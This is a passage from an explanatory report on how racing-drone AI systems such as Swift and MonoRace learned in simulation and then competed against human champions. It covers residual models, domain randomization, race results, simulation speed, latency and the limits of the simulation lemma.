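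exp(−½ × (distance between the states / ℓ)²)

where ℓ is a length that the fitting procedure chooses. States that are ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.61, and states three times as far apart have almost none. The team fitted nine of these models, three each for position, velocity and orientation.

The simulator could then draw new error curves that resembled the recorded ones. Each curve is smooth, so an error that shifts the estimated position to the left at one moment will probably still do so a moment later, as real drift does. Independent random noise at every step would have been easier for the policy to handle because it would tend to cancel out.

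The policy trained for another 20 million interactions in the simulator with both corrections, which would take about ten minutes at the earlier rate. The gate detector did not change. The team then flew the new policy with onboard sensors alone, measured the residuals again and repeated the fine-tuning. In simulation, the second round changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round of correction had given nearly all the improvement this method could offer on this track.

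Correcting an imperfect model was not a new idea. *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (2026), a paper on drone swarms, calls it an established approach in robot learning and cites more recent work in which a drone updates its correction during flight. Swift's correction stayed fixed after training.

### What happened without the correction

Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift's policy with three alternatives. The zero-shot policy trained on simple physics with exact knowledge of the drone's state, then flew without further training. The domain-randomization policy trained with varied physics and observations so that it would tolerate errors in both. The third involved no learning. A program calculated the fastest path in advance, and a conventional controller tried to follow it.

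The comparison took place in simulation, with either simple or realistic physics and either exact or noisy observations. With simple physics and exact observations, every method completed the course, and the precomputed path gave the fastest lap. With realistic physics, noisy observations or both, none of the three alternatives completed a lap. Swift's policy finished in all four combinations, and its laps became only slightly slower.

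The test favoured Swift because the noise came from the same residual model that its policy had trained with. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that comparing methods with and without real-world data is not entirely fair, so they gave all the alternatives the same noise model and repeated the test with simple physics. The alternatives completed more of the track than before, but only Swift's policy completed it reliably. Swift's original advantage therefore came partly from better data and partly from how it used them.

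These results also do not measure how the policy from the first 50 minutes would have raced without its correction. Unlike the zero-shot alternative, that policy had trained on the realistic aerodynamic model. It flew the three data-collection flights on the physical track, with motion capture providing its position. This suggests that the simulated physics was already good enough for the real drone to fly the course, and that the larger remaining problem was perception.

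Domain randomization failed here, but it had worked for an earlier racing drone trained by some of the same researchers. *Deep Drone Racing* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that the drone flew with no real-world fine-tuning. In that system, the neural network handled perception, and a conventional planner and controller flew the drone. For Swift, the team measured the errors of one drone on one track instead of preparing the policy for many possible drones. A policy trained to tolerate a wide range of physics is often somewhat slower on the drone it actually flies.

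### Was it pure simulation?

Every update to the control policy came from simulated experience, all 120 million interactions of it. In that sense Swift learned to race in simulation. The rest of the system depended on physical data:

| Part of the system | Physical data that it used |
|---|---|
| Gate detector | Tens of thousands of images with the gates marked by hand |
| Map of the track | The positions of the real gates |
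| Aerodynamic model | Flights under motion capture, some of them on the race track |
| Flight-controller and motor models | Logs from the real flight controller |
| Residual models | Three flights on the race track under motion capture, about 50 seconds in all |

Swift's approach is therefore better described as "hybrid", the term Kaufmann and colleagues use, than as "pure simulation". Davide Scaramuzza, who leads the Zurich group, said in a University of Zurich press release that an AI in a physical sport has to learn about the drone and its environment "by interacting with the physical world". Clark (2023) also wrote in *Import AI 340*, a newsletter on AI research, that Swift had trained only "partially" in simulation.

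The 50 seconds of real flight covers only the data for Swift's residual models. It leaves out the flights used for the aerodynamic model (the paper does not give their length) and everything the researchers had learned from years of earlier drones. Kaufmann and colleagues compare their use of data from the track to the pilots' week of practice on it, which is reasonable for judging whether the competition was fair. The kind of data matters more for the question of whether computation can replace physical trials. The researchers used the real flights to measure the drone and its sensors, while the trial and error, with its thousands of crashes, took place in simulation.

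As with the pinball table, somebody still had to examine the equipment. Swift shows that a short examination can be enough, at least when engineers already understand the physics well and can check that understanding with an instrument as precise as motion capture.

### The results

Swift won 5 of its 9 races against Vanover, 4 of 7 against Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Schaepper. It also flew the fastest race of the event, about half a second quicker than Vanover's best.

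Swift's 15 wins in 25 races are good evidence that it was at about the champions' level, which is what the paper's title claims. The win count alone cannot establish that Swift was better than they were, because a fair coin lands heads at least 15 times in 25 tosses about 21% of the time.

In its ten losses, Swift collided with its opponent four times, hit a gate four times and was slower only twice. The crashes were partly a result of how it raced. Swift had no information about the other drone and always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas a human pilot can slow down when clearly ahead to reduce the risk of crashing, or take more risks when behind. The paper doesn't give a similar breakdown of Swift's 15 wins, and human crashes may have contributed to some of them.

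Swift gained most of its time at the start and in tight turns, while the pilots were faster on some other parts of the course. In the Split-S, the pilots were quicker at the beginning and end of the manoeuvre but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift learned to optimise over a longer stretch of the course, whereas research on human pilots indicates that they plan no more than one gate ahead. The pilots turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did. Although Swift's reward favoured keeping the next gate in view, it learned to fly some turns without seeing the gate, relying on inertial readings and other features of the room.

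Swift reacted faster than the human pilots and could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

### Where Swift failed

Swift's perception system relied on the track looking as it had during training. Too much light in the hangar could make it fail, according to the University of Zurich. The human pilots coped better with such changes. They could also hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked, while Swift had never trained to recover from a crash. Leonard Bauersfeld, one of its designers, told New Hampshire Public Radio that when a rival bumps the drone, "it has no idea how to handle this and crashes".

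The same report notes that Swift worked only on the course it had trained on. A new course needs a new map and more simulated practice, which take little effort, but it may also need new measurements. Kaufmann and colleagues write that the errors in perception and physics depend on the environment, the drone, the track and the sensors. The 50 seconds of flight therefore provided knowledge of only one drone in one hangar. De Croon's commentary lists what a drone would have to handle to beat people on any course, including wind, changing light, less distinct gates and other drones.

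More varied data could fix some of these problems. Kaufmann and colleagues propose training the gate detector and the perception correction under a wide range of conditions, but this would require more physical work before each policy was ready. Scaramuzza's laboratory, the Robotics and Perception Group, has since worked on policies that can fly unfamiliar tracks and on residual models that adjust to disturbances the drone cannot observe directly.

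Swift's reliance on motion capture during preparation was also a limitation, because a team visiting an outside competition might not have motion-capture cameras there, or even access to the track beforehand. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) note in *MonoRace* that the earlier victory over human champions took place in a "controlled indoor environment". *On Your Own* (2025) reports matching professional pilots in a setting where measurements as exact as those from motion capture were never available.

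## Have later racing drones confirmed the result?

Swift raced on a track that its makers had set up, in a hangar where they had measured its errors with motion capture. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held a harder test, in which the organisers supplied the drones and chose the track and the hall. MonoRace, a system from Delft University of Technology, won it and beat three human world champions. Nine months later, in the same league, a human champion narrowly beat another team's drone.

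### A race on someone else's track

A2RL ran the 2025 event with the Drone Champions League, a professional racing series, on 11 and 12 April. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (2026) wrongly dates the race to November 2025. DroneXL's *TU Delft’s AI-Powered Drone Outpaces Human Champions in Historic A2RL Victory* (2025) reported the win on 18 April, and an article from KAIST (2026), the Korean university whose team came third, also dates the race to April 2025.

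Bahnam and colleagues, who built MonoRace, write that the organisers banned external positioning systems at every stage and that the hall had no motion capture. Teams could not alter the track or survey it precisely. The track had 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres across, in a space of 76 by 18 metres, and each race was two laps.

Delft's drone, MonoRace, beat 13 other AI teams, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*, and then entered a knockout tournament against human pilots. The official results list its times as 17.18 seconds in the first heat and 16.59 in the second, with an X instead of a time for each human opponent. Both the drone and the human pilot have an X in the final. An X presumably means that the racer did not complete the two laps, and Bahnam and colleagues do not explain how the organisers settled the final. Live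 Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that MonoRace posted faster times than three former world champions, but none of the three recorded a time in the heat against it. The human times from other heats were all slower than the drone's, so it would probably have won even if its opponents had finished.

In April 2025, one very good team could beat the champions, but most of the other machines were far behind. KAIST and another AI team, Fly for Future, each lost a quarter-final to a human pilot without recording a time. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a system that reached the podium in several categories, yet its top speed in the time trial was 43.2 km/h, while MonoRace reached 102 km/h.

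MonoRace could not detect other drones. In a race between four drones, it caught up with slower ones, flew into one of them and came third.

### One camera and a small network

The drone carried a single camera with a rolling shutter, which records an image line by line and so distorts it when the drone moves quickly. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate. A second program fits straight lines to the gate's edges and takes the points where they cross as its corners. As with Swift, the software works out the drone's position from those corners and a map of the gates, and a Kalman filter merges it with the inertial readings. (Live Science reports that MonoRace used no preloaded map, but the preprint by Bahnam and colleagues describes one.)

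Images reach the filter late, by 17 milliseconds in the team's simulations, and a drone at top speed flies nearly half a metre in that time. The filter uses each image to correct its estimate of where the drone was when the image was taken, then recalculates the drone's present position from the newer inertial readings. This cut the typical position error in simulation from 29 to 10 centimetres.

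Hard turns and vibration also pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and its false readings made the drone crash. The team added a check that compares each reading with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone, and uses the prediction when the two differ by more than 22 m/s². The network that won the time trial crashed in two of four flights without this correction and in none of three with it. Seven flights is a small sample, but in recorded data from one crash, the corrected filter also tracked the drone into the gate while the uncorrected one lost it.

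The control policy takes in 24 numbers and has three layers of 64 nodes, with about 10,000 adjustable weights, half as many as Swift's. It sends commands straight to the four motors 500 times a second. Swift's policy relied on an ordinary flight controller to run the motors, and that controller behaves unpredictably when the motors are near their limits. Delft's team didn't use one, so they only had to model how the motors respond.

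### What MonoRace learned in simulation and what it took from real flights

MonoRace's policy was trained with the same algorithm as Swift's, proximal policy optimization. De Croon, a MonoRace designer who also wrote the *Nature* commentary on Swift, told Live Science that training took "millions of tries" in a fast simulator that computed only physics and drew no images.

The team fitted the simulated drone's thrust, drag and motor response to logs from real flights, and added more aerodynamic terms after collecting data at higher speeds. To measure how the drone's uneven weight distribution affected its rotation, they took off the propellers and threw it spinning through the air.

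They then used domain randomization, varying nearly every fitted value in the simulator, often by 40 or 50% in either direction. In training one network, they varied the motors' response time from 12.5 to 37.5 milliseconds around a measured value of 25. Randomization had failed in the Zurich group's comparison, but MonoRace shows that engineers can use it to train a champion-level drone without residual models, at least when they have fitted the basic physics to the real machine.

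Training for reliability reduced speed somewhat. During the competition the team trained several networks and named each after its best time. M23, the most reliable, completed 88% of its 43 flights. M17 won the time trial and completed five of its seven flights. For M16, the fastest, the team varied the thrust coefficient by only 15%, compared with 50% for M23. The simulator predicted the networks' real completion times well but not how often they crashed, because it did not properly reproduce the errors in the drone's estimate of its position.

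Physical trials also exposed a fault in the reward. An early network overheated the motors by switching them back and forth between minimum and maximum power, so the team added a penalty for large changes in the motor commands.

The gate-detecting network trained on one real image for every seven synthetic ones, which the team made by pasting pictures of gates onto backgrounds such as warehouses and car parks. Another use of real data replaced motion capture. The camera sat on a flexible mount, and its angle shifted whenever the drone hit something. After a crash, the team flew the course with one of the safer networks, and a program tried different camera angles until the mapped gates, projected into the recorded images, lined up with the gates that the drone had seen. It scored each attempt by

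overlap = area covered by both outlines / area covered by either outline

In one test on race data, 40 attempts raised the average overlap from 0.64 to 0.78 and brought the angles to within about one degree of a conventional calibration. The team used the gates as a reference because it knew their size, so the Delft method would need some other object of known size in a place without gates. Swift's designers had needed a room full of cameras for similar work.

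### The human win in January 2026

At the league's next championship, in January 2026, MinChan Kim, a world champion in first-person-view racing, faced a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Fast Company Middle East reports that Kim won the best-of-nine series 5–4 after the drone hit a gate in the last race. Like MonoRace, the drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor.

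The score is weak evidence of which of them was better. Two equally matched racers would be tied after eight races about 27% of the time. If one had a 60% chance of winning each race, they would still be tied about 23% of the time. Kim's win does show that human champions could still compete after the Delft result. Swift had also lost races the way this drone did, by hitting gates.

TII Racing also set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds. This record covers only autonomous drones, so it doesn't show that the drone was faster than Kim. City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* reports that Delft's laboratory won the main multi-drone race. The win suggests that the laboratory had partly fixed the weakness of the previous April.

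### Several drones against one pilot

By then, the Zurich group had also started working on multi-drone races. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to race against up to three other drones.

Four drones whose policies were trained together almost never collided with one another, but each policy had adapted to its particular partners. When copies of a single policy raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the course on average. Policies trained alone did worse because all four copies chose the same racing line, and they collided at the first gate in 85% of these simulated races.

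Geles and colleagues instead used league self-play, in which the learner races against many kinds of opponent. Three-quarters of the time, the training program drew opponents from saved earlier versions of the learner. It chose the kth version with a probability proportional to k^0.9, so the 50th was about four times as likely to appear as the 10th. The rest of the time, it drew from a fixed league of 20 other policies, four of which had trained alone and ignored other drones. Opponents were invisible and the learner could fly through them until it was able to fly the course.

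The reward combined progress towards the next gate with a small bonus for race position, a penalty for fast rotation and a penalty for flying too close to another drone:

penalty = (0.01 × speed + 1) × exp(−7 × (d − 0.1) / 0.1)

Here speed is in metres per second and d is the distance to the nearest opponent in metres. The penalty applies only when d is below 0.2. At 20 m/s it is about 0.001 at 20 centimetres, 0.036 at 15 centimetres and 1.2 at 10 centimetres. The policy could therefore race close to opponents with almost no penalty until contact was imminent. The simulator also modelled the air that each drone's propellers push down onto the drones below.

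In simulated four-drone races, the league policies averaged 4.96 seconds a lap, compared with 4.93 for policies that had trained alone. Across groups of up to eight identical drones, the league policies crashed 23% of the time and the solo-trained policies 78%. The solo-trained policies still took the largest share of first places, and Geles and colleagues accept that these policies might be the better choice when only winning matters.

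For the physical races, the opponent was Marvin Schaepper, who had also raced Swift:

| Configuration | Races | Average share of the course completed by the drones | Average share completed by Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 4 | 92% | 58% |

The percentages are the average share of the 21 gates that each racer passed before crashing, not the share of races finished. Schaepper passed 56 of a possible 105 gates, or 53%. A drone won all nine races. Schaepper came second in one, after two of the drones collided.

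If the drones and Schaepper were equally good, the drones would win all five one-on-one races about 3% of the time, so they were probably better than him under these conditions. But the conditions favoured them. A motion-capture system with 42 cameras supplied the position and velocity of every racer, including Schaepper, who saw only the view from his own drone. The drones' policies ran on a desktop computer rather than on the drones themselves.

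The drones also started differently, from a hover, while Schaepper preferred to take off from a podium at the same distance from the first gate. The team delayed each drone by a random 50 to 250 milliseconds to imitate human reaction times. In solo trials, Schaepper's best opening lap was still more than a second slower than the policy's, but his best lap from a flying start was within a tenth of a second of the policy's.

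Geles and colleagues conclude that competitive pressure led Schaepper to take risks that the policy did not take. This fits with his solo trials, all of which he completed without a crash. But he told them that a pilot who falls behind early has to fly more dangerously to catch up. His slower starts may have caused some crashes, and his view of the race may have caused others. With one human pilot and nine races, the experiment cannot separate these explanations. A fairer comparison would give the drones only onboard cameras, which Geles and colleagues propose as future work.

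The policy went from the simulator to the physical drones with no further training (zero-shot transfer), but the simulator's model of the drone already contained real flight data. With an accurate model, the team varied thrust and drag by only 10% during training, far less than Delft did.

### Learning from the camera image

All the drones that raced human pilots in the Zurich and Delft experiments used a separate system to supply the policy with the drone's position. Engineers build and tune these systems by hand, and MonoRace's works only with rectangular gates of known size. A policy that learned directly from camera images might not need a separate system. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by the same Delft laboratory to train such a policy.

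SkyDreamer's policy receives a black-and-white mask showing which pixels belong to a gate, along with the drone's rotation rates and motor speeds, and it sends commands to the motors. The training program first builds a world model, a neural network that predicts what the drone will observe after each action. It then trains the policy on the world model's predictions, which reduces the need for slower simulation. During training, the world model also learns to recover the drone's true position, its camera angle and properties such as its maximum motor speed. In flight, it estimates these from the masks and sensor readings alone. For example, it can detect that the battery is running down, and the policy adjusts the drone's path.

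SkyDreamer flew a physical drone at up to 21 m/s, with accelerations of up to 6 g and all computation on board. Several earlier systems of this kind had flown using artificial images, which a computer generated from the drone's position as measured by motion capture. SkyDreamer used the drone's real camera, but a separate network turned each picture into a mask, so the policy did not learn from raw images. The team also had to map the course beforehand. Verraest and colleagues say only that its performance is "likely" to be at champion level. That is a reasonable judgement from its speed and acceleration, but confirming it would require races against champions.

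### Which claims other teams have repeated

Two universities have now built drones that learned to race in simulation and then beat human champions. Delft's result is a strong replication because the team used different sensors, a different way of commanding the motors and randomization instead of residual models, on a drone and a track that the organisers had chosen. The team also didn't need motion capture during preparation. The professional-level flights in *On Your Own* and TII Racing's narrow defeat are further evidence that drones using only onboard sensors can compete with very good pilots.

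The evidence that machines reliably beat champions is weaker. Swift lost 10 of its 25 races, MonoRace won a short knockout in which several racers failed to finish, and TII Racing lost its series. Only Geles and colleagues have a near-perfect record against a human, and they set it in an instrumented room. No other group has repeated their finding that a drone can race safely among several others and a human pilot. Delft's multi-drone win in 2026 involved only machines.

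The AI Grand Prix, a competition from the American defence company Anduril, is a larger test of transfer from simulation. Teams first race their software in a virtual environment, and the best then move to identical physical drones that they may not modify. The organisers scheduled the virtual stage for May to July 2026 and a physical qualifier for September, according to the AI Grand Prix website, and the final for November 2026 in Columbus, Ohio, according to the Drone Champions League's *News & Press* page. Because the hardware is the same, differences between teams should mostly reflect their software. But the AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules* let finalists refine their code on the final course before race day, so even a very fast win would not show how well a drone can race on a course it has never flown.

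## What did simulation speed up, and what stayed at the pace of the physical world?

The racing drones practised in simulation and then flew in a physical hall, so their recorded times give a rough measure of what computation can speed up. Simulation compressed weeks of practice into hours. Faster reactions cut race times by only a few per cent, and researchers still needed six years to get from the first autonomous drone race to beating champions.

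### Weeks of practice in hours

Geles and colleagues trained their 2026 racing policy on 200 million environment interactions. The simulated drone chose a new command 50 times a second, so each interaction covered 20 milliseconds of flight:

200,000,000 × 0.02 seconds = 4,000,000 seconds, or about 46 days

Training took about 27 hours (97,200 seconds) on a computer with one graphics card. It covered 4,000,000 seconds of simulated flight, about 41 times as much as a single drone could fly in that time without a break. The 27 hours include the updates to the neural networks, but not the earlier training of the opponents in the league.

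Swift's first 100 million interactions took 50 minutes. If they amounted to 23 days in the air, as New Hampshire Public Radio reported, each interaction also covered 20 milliseconds, and Swift practised at about 670 times real time. The 2026 training was probably slower because the simulator had to compute four drones and their airflow at once, and because the policy was a larger network with a memory of earlier moments.

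A physical drone would have needed much longer than 46 days. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2024) write in *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation* that collecting this much data in the real world is often impractical, partly because drones break easily. Each simulated flight in the 2026 training lasted at most 30 seconds, so there were at least 133,000 flights. If one in ten had ended in a crash and each repair had taken ten minutes, the repairs would have added another 93 days.

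The speed-up came from running many copies at once. The 2026 simulator ran 144 races in parallel at a combined 41 times real time, so each race advanced at only about 0.29 times real time. Each race moved forward five seconds between policy updates, and there were 5,500 updates. In principle, 144 physical halls could have supplied the same experience in 27,500 seconds of flying, or under eight hours, but they would have needed 576 drones that never crashed or ran out of battery. Extra simulated copies cost very little and needed no repairs.

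### Why the less efficient learner finished first

Human pilots learn a course from far less flying than Swift does. The records from Swift's event include more than 300 laps by each pilot, counting the practice week and the races. At about 5.7 seconds a lap, 300 laps take a little under half an hour. Swift trained for 23 simulated days, more than a thousand times as long, though the pilots may have flown laps that are not in the records.

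The pilots were therefore much more sample-efficient, but Swift took less calendar time. The two measures can point in opposite directions because

learning time = amount of practice / speed of practice

A pilot who flies for half an hour in a week spends about 0.3% of that time practising. The rest goes on sleep, batteries, repairs and everything else. Swift needed over a thousand times as much practice but got it over 200,000 times as fast, so it finished in 50 minutes, while the pilot took a week. Without a simulator, Swift would have needed 23 days of continuous flying, and the pilot would have finished first.

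This comparison leaves out the pilots' earlier years of flying. Someone who flew for an hour a day would take about three years to match the 46 days of practice in the 2026 training. But a pilot can use that experience on any course, while the policy learned only one. Marvin Schaepper practiced for two hours before the 2026 trials, compared with the policy's 27 hours of training, but he already knew the course from earlier experiments.

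### Thousands of simulated robots at once

Newer simulators run many more copies on one graphics card. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed of its own software library with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. With 8,192 copies on a single consumer card, the library computed about 378,000 steps a second when it had to check for contacts between all parts of the body, and about 728,000 on a different task with only a few possible contacts. Each step covered 20 milliseconds, so the copies together gained about 7,600 to 14,600 seconds of simulated experience per real second.

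Those rates include calculating observations and rewards, but not training a network. The robots received the same empty command at every step. The drone figures below do include training, so the rows are not a ranking of simulators.

| Simulation | Copies | Speed of all copies together | Speed of each copy | Learning included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, assuming 20 ms steps | 100 | 670 × real time | 6.7 × | Yes |
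| Four-drone races, Geles and colleagues | 144 | 41 × | 0.29 × | Yes |
| Humanoid, all contacts, Al-Hafez and colleagues | 8,192 | 7,600 × | 0.92 × | No |
| Humanoid, few contacts, Al-Hafez and colleagues | 8,192 | 14,600 × | 1.8 × | No |

Each humanoid's simulation ran at roughly real-time speed, but a single copy can run faster when it has the computer to itself. On an ordinary processor, Al-Hafez and colleagues measured 1,126 to 1,957 steps a second, or 23 to 39 times real time. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of household tasks for simulated humanoids, reports 7 to 11 times real time for one robot, falling to 4 to 6 times when the program also renders images from three small cameras. Even at 39 times real time, a chore that takes a robot an hour would take about a minute and a half to simulate once, and running more copies in parallel would not shorten that.

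Some larger headline figures cannot be converted into seconds of robot time. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a paper by the developers of another simulator, reports over 1.6 million steps a second on eight graphics cards, including learning, for a robot arm opening a drawer. But *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, notes that *Isaac Lab* gives no physics time step for any task, which a reader would need to make the conversion.

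A simulator's speed is also no measure of its accuracy. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven simulators against a physical experiment in which a steel ball rolled down a slope into a stack of 27 small cubes. They repeated the real collision 16 times and compared where the cubes lay after five seconds. Even with the best possible pairing of real and simulated cubes, the most accurate simulator was off by 2.5 centimetres on average. Some simulators also gave different results from identical starting conditions. Whether errors of this size matter depends on the precision the task requires.

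### Delay and frame rate

Once a drone is in the air, it has to wait for information in two ways. The first is sensorimotor latency, the delay between an event reaching the sensors and the resulting action, which was 40 milliseconds for Swift and averages about 220 milliseconds for expert pilots. The second is the wait between camera frames. Swift's camera took 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds, while the pilots' cameras took 120, or one every 8 milliseconds.

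At 20 metres a second, a drone travels 0.8 metres during a latency of 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres during one of 220. This delay determines how old the information is when the drone acts on it. Between pictures, the drone travels 67 centimetres at Swift's frame rate and 17 centimetres at the pilots'. The frame rate determines how long an event can go unseen and, in Swift's case, how often the software could check its position against a gate.

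Improving either frame rate or latency does little for the other. The 2024 drone from Geles and colleagues sent 60 pictures a second to a computer on the ground, with a transmission delay of 33 milliseconds. Doubling the frame rate would have supplied twice as many pictures, each with the same delay. Swift kept its advantage in latency despite its slower camera. If something happened just after one picture, Swift might wait 33 milliseconds for the next and take 40 more to act, but the total of 73 milliseconds is still only a third of a pilot's average latency.

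A faster computer can remove part of the delay. Swift's policy, for example, took 8 milliseconds to calculate each command. But faster computation does not shorten the time the motors then need to change speed. The motors on the 2026 drones had a time constant of 33 milliseconds, so they completed 63% of a change in that time and 95% in about a tenth of a second. Geles and colleagues also added a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds to the commands during training. The policy could learn to fly well despite late commands, but this training did not shorten the delay on the real drone.

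A short reaction time helps most when something unexpected happens. Suppose a gust starts to accelerate a drone sideways at 5 m/s². The drone drifts by ½ × 5 × t² before it is corrected, which is 4 millimetres for the controller's 40-millisecond delay and 12 centimetres for the pilot's 220. But most of a race is predictable, and a pilot who knows that a turn is coming can offset the delay by starting the manoeuvre 220 milliseconds early.

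### What limits a lap

This helps explain why Swift's best race was only half a second faster than the best human race, although its delay was less than a fifth of the pilots'. A race lasted about 17 seconds, so the margin was about 3%. Nobody could anticipate the starting signal exactly, and there Swift took off an average of 120 milliseconds before the pilots.

The margin was larger in the 2026 time trials, but the different starts can account for all of it. The policy's best three-lap race took 16.065 seconds and Schaepper's took 17.109, a difference of 1.044 seconds, or about 6% of his time. Schaepper started from a podium and the policy from a hover, and his best opening lap was 1.087 seconds slower than the policy's. These opening laps may not come from the best races, though. With a flying start, the best laps were 5.10 and 5.19 seconds, a difference of less than 2%.

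Both racers were close to what the drone could physically do. A drone's acceleration depends on its thrust, its mass, gravity and drag. The 2026 drones weighed 0.22 kilograms and could produce 14 newtons of thrust, which gives 14/0.22, or about 64 m/s². Some of that thrust has to hold the drone up. In a level turn, the most that remains for changing direction is

a = √(63.6² − 9.8²) ≈ 63 m/s²

The highest steady speed around a level turn of radius r is √(a × r). For a radius of 2 metres, this is about 11 metres a second, and a half-circle takes at least 0.56 seconds. A better controller cannot fly that turn faster. It could choose a different path, such as a wider curve or a dive in which gravity helps, but the gates limit its options.

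More powerful motors would bring diminishing returns. The time for the half-circle is π × √(r/a), so doubling the available acceleration cuts it by only 29%. On the straights, drag grows roughly with the square of speed and uses up an increasing share of the thrust. Such changes also require building and testing new hardware.

The simulated races suggest that little time was left to gain. Policies trained alone and optimized only for speed averaged 4.93 seconds a lap, 5% less than Schaepper's best real lap. Faster laps may be possible, and the simulator may have made laps slightly too easy or too hard. But a system that computed a million times faster would still have to fly a drone with the same thrust and mass through the same gates. It would gain more from avoiding crashes than from flying faster, since crashes caused eight of Swift's ten losses and ended many of Schaepper's races.

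### Six years of building and testing

The first autonomous drone-racing competition took place in 2016. By 2018, researchers were using deep neural networks to find the next gate in a camera image. The AlphaPilot drones of 2019 were still far slower than professional pilots. Swift's win came in June 2022.

Swift's final policy needed about an hour of training, including the fine-tuning, compared with the roughly 53,000 hours in six years. Simulation may still have saved a lot of time, because researchers trained many other policies along the way, and each one might have needed weeks of flying and thousands of crashes without it. But once training takes an hour, making it instant saves only an hour per attempt.

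Much of the remaining work was physical. Engineers had to build drones light and powerful enough to race while carrying a camera and a computer. They also had to fly the drones to collect data for system identification, which means fitting a model's coefficients to measurements of the real machine. The aerodynamic model behind Swift's simulator dates from 2021. Simulation did not eliminate this work or the flight tests, and it made accurate measurements more important.

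The six years also included much thinking, such as inventing training methods and writing software, which a faster thinker could have shortened. The published record doesn't include a breakdown of the time. By Amdahl's law, instant thought would have cut the six years to one at best if building and flight testing took one year, or to three if they took three.

Testing against people stayed slow even in 2026. Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 simulated four-drone races to compare their training methods. At 16 seconds each, those races would have taken 12 days to fly back to back in a physical hall. Their physical experiments included 18 races between two or more racers, and Schaepper flew in nine. By the coin-toss calculation, it takes about 200 races to distinguish a racer who wins 60% of the time from an equal opponent. At five minutes a race, including the reset, a human pilot would have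 to race for about 17 hours.

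## Why do some skills transfer from simulation while others do not?

Drone racing is well suited to simulation. A drone flies through open air, touches nothing unless it makes a mistake, and finishes in under 20 seconds. A walking robot's feet hit the ground repeatedly in that time, a robot hand has to press on objects, and a car shares the road with people. Each of these is another thing that can be simulated incorrectly, and some errors do much more damage than others.

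### How small errors build up

A simulator that is nearly right at every step can still be badly wrong about a whole task, because each step starts from the result of the last. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how far a policy's total reward in a simulator can differ from its total in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it as

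|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T / (2 × (1 − γ)²)

Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. V is the expected total reward in reality, and V̂ is the expected total in the simulator. The discount factor γ is just below 1 and makes later rewards count slightly less. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. ε_R is the largest error in the reward for one step. ε_T measures errors in what happens next, with the simulator assigning at most ε_T/2 of the probability to the wrong outcomes at each step.

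The second term grows with the square of the effective horizon because a longer task offers more chances to go wrong, and each mistake can spoil more of the remaining reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the reward itself matter less because they grow only in proportion to the horizon.

Suppose a simulator has the rewards exactly right but misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step, so that ε_T is 0.002. With γ at 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, or two seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second. The largest possible total reward is 100, and the lemma allows an error of up to 9.9. With γ at 0.999, the horizon is 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. The largest possible total reward is 1,000, and the lemma allows an error of up to 999. Making the horizon ten times as long therefore raises the maximum error from about 10% of the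 largest possible reward to almost 100%.

Lobel and Parr show that the lemma exaggerates, because it can count the same probability as misplaced more than once. Their tighter limit, when the rewards are exact, is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ × (1 − ε_T/2))

This gives about 9 out of 100 for the short task and 500 out of 1,000 for the long one. No general limit can be lower, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. Their case is like a robot that never falls in reality but in simulation has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step and never gets up after a fall.

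Most robots can stop an error from growing, for example by noticing a stumble and recovering. The lemma therefore describes the danger in tasks where mistakes are permanent, but is of little use for tasks where the policy can correct them.

### Measuring the machine or varying the simulator

Engineers have two main remedies. The first, system identification, uses measurements of the real machine to reduce the error at each step, as Swift's residual models did. For *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tasks from the company X Square Robot, engineers tuned the control of their simulated arms until the same commands moved the simulated and real arms to within millimetres of each other. The work requires instruments and access to the robot, and *MolmoB0T* (2026), a paper on training robot arms in simulation, calls it "painstaking". The result also describes only one machine, and engineers may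 need to redo the work when a joint wears or somebody changes the gripper.

Domain randomization trains the policy to tolerate the simulator's errors rather than correcting them. It needs fewer measurements, but it makes learning harder. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that randomization and rough terrain had increased training time for humanoid robots from minutes back to hours. Randomization can also reduce performance, as it did for Delft's racing drone. Someone also has to choose which properties to vary, and the policy isn't trained to tolerate errors in the ones they overlook.

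Most teams measure what they can and randomize the rest. How well this works depends largely on what the simulator has to model.

### Walking

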